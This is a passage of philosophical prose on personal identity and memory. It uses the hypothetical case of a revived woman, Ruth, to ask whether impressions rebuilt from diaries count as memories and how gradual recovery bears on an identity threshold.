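The people who revive Ruth might try to fill the gaps with her letters, diaries and photographs. According to *Beyond Memory*, such records can support continuity but can't fully replace the psychological connections inside the person, and they may distort the past. Suppose 50 of Ruth's memories survive, and she pictures another 450 events only because she has read about them. Like the climber's impression of a shout, these mental images would not be memories of the events. She might sincerely say she remembers 500 events but have only 50 direct memory connections with her earlier life.

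The 450 impressions could still be valuable to her. They would help her recognise her sister, understand old jokes and take up unfinished plans. If she adopted those plans as her own, they might begin to shape her life again. But a stranger who studied the same diaries could acquire the same 450 impressions.

Genuine recovery might also be gradual. Suppose Ruth wakes with five memories and regains the rest over a year as her brain heals. If identity required 200 memories that she could recall at the time, the woman in the hospital would not be Ruth until she regained the 200th. More plausibly, she is Ruth from the start but can't yet recall most of her past. A threshold would be more plausible if it counted all the memories her brain still holds, including those she can't yet recall. In that case, nobody could tell from the five memories she has on waking whether she meets it.
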